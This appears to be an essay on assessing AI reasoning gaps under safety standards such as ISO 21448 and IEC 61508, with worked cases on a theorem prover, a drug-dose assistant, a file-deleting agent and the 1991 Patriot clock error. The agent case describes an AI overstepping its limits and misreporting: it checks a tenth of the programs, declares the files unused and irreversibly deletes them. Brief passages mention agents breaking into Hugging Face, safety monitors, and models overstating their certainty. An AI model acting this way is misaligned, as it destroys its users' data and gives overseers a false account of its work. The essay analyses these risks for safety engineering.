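A controller can run exactly as its engineers intended and still be unable to do its job safely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addresses this problem for road vehicles in ISO 21448, which distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. The specification may have a gap, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included, or the technology may be too limited. One example given of the second kind is "limited calculation performance", so the standard can cover a reasoning gap.

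An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system was already poor at recognising objects, but this weakness did no harm until the car met that sign in those circumstances. For the water controller, the insufficiency is that simulating a schedule takes a week, and the triggering condition might be a sudden loss of supply that forces a choice within an hour.

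Engineers can respond by improving the system, restricting what it does or handing control to a person. They can also plan a minimal risk condition, a state the vehicle enters to reduce risk when it can't complete its trip. The standard uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system should work, and ISO includes the system's computing capabilities among them. The controller's domain could therefore include the condition "at least a week to simulate any new schedule", and the controller would use the old schedule whenever it had less time.

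Engineers then test the hazardous situations they know about and estimate the remaining risk from those they don't. After release, they monitor the vehicles for new hazardous situations. They compare the results with an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres.

ISO acknowledges that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different measures. The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 and assumes that a vehicle is safe if it does what its designers intended. A reviewer assessing a reasoning gap has to test that assumption.

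### Where these methods strain

An engineer has to know what a system is for to tell whether a failure is dangerous or only unhelpful. Analog Devices makes this point about computer chips, whose makers must assume a use before they decide which failures are dangerous. The problem is worse for a general AI model, because the same arithmetic error might spoil a pupil's homework or cause an overdose.

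*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains to general AI models and assessing the risk of each intended use separately. It argues that trying to evaluate a model for every conceivable task first would be unproductive. This approach works for a hospital that buys a model for one job, but it works less well for an agent that chooses its own tools and subtasks, because nobody can list the agent's uses in advance. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had left the setting their evaluators intended.

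Vehicle engineers can estimate how often a triggering condition occurs by studying traffic. But a planner's own choices partly determine how often it meets its weak spots, because choosing the plan it rates highest favours plans it has overrated (the optimizer's curse). Cars also have an obvious fallback, stopping somewhere safe, whereas an agent that has moved half a company's accounts to a new database may do damage whether it continues, stops or undoes the move.

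One response is to add a monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one that detects failures in an AI component, triggers a safe state, and keeps a record that auditors can trace. This fits the logic of IEC 61508 well, but the monitor must detect the failure in time, and for some wrong calculations, detecting the error is as hard as correcting it.

Setting a target for reasoning is difficult even for cars. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components, but that the standard is vague about how to do this. An engineer can't work out how often the planning software may be wrong from a limit of one accident per million kilometres alone. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites the view that neither ISO 21448 nor traditional functional safety deals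 sufficiently with AI in cars. Setting a target is probably harder for a general agent, because its tasks are more varied than a car's.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 distinguishes three classes of AI-related software, according to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a notice from the British standards body BSI. The draft applies to algorithms in class I, and to those in class II if developers also meet the requirements of another specification. For class III, the draft scope mentions only the hardware that runs the algorithms. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

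### Failures of intent and failures of competence

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, regardless of how well it succeeds. A human assistant doing her best can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. By this definition, a water controller that tries to protect the pipes but miscalculates the pressure is aligned but not competent enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly competent, and the problem was what they were trying to do.

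The reviewer can ask whether the harm would still have happened if the system had got the calculation right. If not, better reasoning is a possible remedy; otherwise, it may only help the system do something its operators never wanted.

Researchers disagree about whether failures of competence belong to alignment. Defenders of the narrow definition, which excludes them, think it still covers a large share of the ways AI could go badly wrong, and that these problems are unusually solvable. One defender gave the analogy of someone who must say whether 21 coin tosses produced more heads than tails. She could build a machine that misreports each toss with a probability of 1%, or attempt a perfect machine that she has only a 50% chance of finishing in time. The first option gives the right answer about 97% of the time, and the second 75%, if she guesses whenever she fails to finish. An imperfect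 solution that people can build may therefore be the better choice.

A critic accepted that compromises make sense under time pressure but saw no reason to give up on rigorous solutions so soon. She also doubted that researchers could separate intent from competence in practice. She listed more than a dozen features of a training scheme, including a confidence threshold for risky actions, and could not tell which ones alignment in the narrow sense required. The defender replied that a system with the right intentions should have most of these features anyway, though not in every situation.

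That exception matters for reasoning gaps because a threshold won't stop a controller that is certain, without good reason, that a risky act is safe, even if the controller is well-meaning and tries to apply the threshold. Good intentions make a system more likely to ask for help when it knows it is unsure, but they make much less difference when it doesn't realize it should be unsure.

Some reasoning failures are hard to classify. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models sometimes write proofs containing a step that they reject when shown it alone. If a model has information that its answer is doubtful but reports certainty because training rewarded confident answers, this could be a lack of ability or a failure to try to be honest. The classification affects which researchers work on the problem and which remedy they try first. A safety review has to cover both kinds of failure, because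 a wrong dose affects the patient the same way in either case.

### A theorem prover that returns "unknown"

Suppose a chip company uses a theorem prover to check that its circuits always divide correctly. The prover searches for an hour, and if it finds neither a proof nor an error, it returns "unknown". The engineers manufacture a circuit only after it has been proved correct. When they get "unknown", they simplify the design or check it by hand.

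This gap is only unhelpful. When the prover can't prove that a chip design is correct, it abstains and the company doesn't make the chip, so the failure can't lead to a chip that gives wrong answers. That would still be true if the prover failed on 90% of designs, although the company might then stop paying for it. A faster prover would save time but wouldn't make the chips safer.

The verdict would reverse if the company's software blocked only designs in which the prover found an error and let those marked "unknown" go ahead. Out of 1,000 designs, the prover might prove 880 correct, find errors in 20 and return "unknown" for 100. If five of those 100 are faulty, the company manufactures five faulty designs, and every chip made from a given faulty design has the same fault. Testing the prover alone would not reveal the danger, because the prover behaves the same whether the software blocks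 "unknown" designs or lets them through.

### A medical assistant that miscalculates a dose

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant calculates drug doses from patients' records, and nurses enter the results into infusion pumps. The hospital needs to measure the error rate on its own patients, because a mathematics test score would be a poor guide to it. Suppose it compares 3,000 of the assistant's doses with pharmacists' independent calculations and finds six that are dangerously high, a rate of 0.2% (95% confidence interval about 0.07% to 0.44%). At 100,000 doses a year, the hospital should expect about 200 dangerous doses, though the true figure could be from about 70 to 440.

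If a pharmacist checks each dose before a nurse gives it, the check works like a safety function under IEC 61508. The frequency of accidents is the frequency of dangerous situations multiplied by the chance that the safety function fails:

$$200\ \text{dangerous doses a year}\times 0.05=10\ \text{overdoses a year}$$

The 5% is the share of dangerous doses that the pharmacists miss, and the hospital has to measure this share too. Pharmacists who see the assistant's figure before doing their own calculation may miss more.

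The average could also hide a group of patients at much higher risk. If 200 of the 3,000 doses were for newborns and four of the six errors were in those doses, the error rate for newborns would be 2%, so the hospital should measure that rate separately.

The gap is a risk because the assistant gives a wrong figure without warning, some errors get past the check, and doctors can't reliably reverse an overdose. The hospital might still be right to use the assistant if its staff made 500 such errors a year without it, but the gap would remain a risk because ten patients a year would still receive an overdose.

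The reasoning gap would be only unhelpful if an ordinary program recalculated every dose from the same records and locked the pump whenever its result differed from the assistant's. The assistant's mistakes would then cause delays instead of overdoses, even if the assistant never improved. Most dose calculations are simple enough for such a program to do exactly. The program would not catch a wrong weight in the patient's record, but that is an error in the data rather than in the reasoning.

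### An agent that makes an irreversible change

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up storage space. It considers deleting a folder of 40,000 old files, which is safe only if no program still needs them. The agent can read the code of all 3,000 programs the company runs, so the answer follows from information it already has. It traces 300 of the programs, finds no use of the folder, reports that the files are unused and permanently deletes them.

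The agent has treated an unfinished calculation as a finished one. Nobody sees the mistake before the deletion or can recover the files afterwards, so this gap is a risk. Deleting the files saves a few dollars of storage, but they might be the only record of what customers owe, so the agent would need very high confidence to justify it. The agent could have kept the folder without harm and reported that 2,700 programs remained unchecked.

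A faster agent would help if it used the extra speed to trace the other programs. But if it cleared ten times as many folders with the same superficial checks, the company would lose more files.

A backup would change the verdict from risky to merely unhelpful if the agent can't delete it, the company has tested it, and it lasts longer than it takes someone to notice the loss. Suppose the company keeps deleted files for 30 days. If a program that runs every night needs them, it fails by the next morning and an engineer restores them. If only the annual tax report needs them, the backup may disappear months before anybody notices, which would make the deletion irreversible. A reviewer therefore has to compare how long the backup lasts with how long the error can stay hidden.

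### The Patriot missile clock error of 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's investigation for Congress, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the computer ran.

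After the radar first detected a missile, the computer predicted where to look for it next, using its speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count to seconds. Its registers held only 24 bits, and a tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the conversion made every time too short by one part in $2^{20}$, or about 0.0001%. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, so the error was

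$$\frac{360{,}000}{2^{20}}\approx 0.3433\ \text{seconds}.$$

GAO calculated that this shifted the search area by 687 metres, so the system looked in the wrong place and did not engage the Scud.

Skeel pointed out that the rounding error alone does not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both pulse times are too short by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. But programmers had adapted the software for fast missiles and added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so nearly the whole 0.3433-second error remained, and a partial improvement in the calculation had turned a harmless limit into a dangerous one.

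The gap counted as a risk on almost every question in the procedure. The battery relied on the calculation to find its target, and the computer gave a wrong answer instead of reporting that it no longer had enough precision. The battery's failure to fire left the barracks undefended, though for many weapons not firing would be safe. Nothing in the system detected the error in time, and nobody could undo the result. Batteries running the same software had the same flaw.

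The new job also made the clock error matter more. The Army had designed the Patriot to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. A Scud travels at about 3,750 miles per hour, so the same clock error shifts the search area two and a half times as far.

Army officials also had a reasoning gap. On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous use. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it reaches 50%, the point at which the system loses a Scud, after about 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to calculate how long a battery could safely run. They assumed that users would not run it long enough to matter, and on 21 February they warned of problems after "very long run times" without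 giving a number. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the Patriot every few hours would have made the rounding limit only unhelpful rather than a risk. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. After an eight-hour run, the clock error was 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the search area by about 55 metres and left the Scud inside it. With regular restarts, the battery would have lost a few minutes of readiness a day, and the clock error would not have stopped it tracking the Scud. It is less certain that its missiles would then have hit the Scud, since Skeel noted serious doubts about the Patriot's ability to do that.
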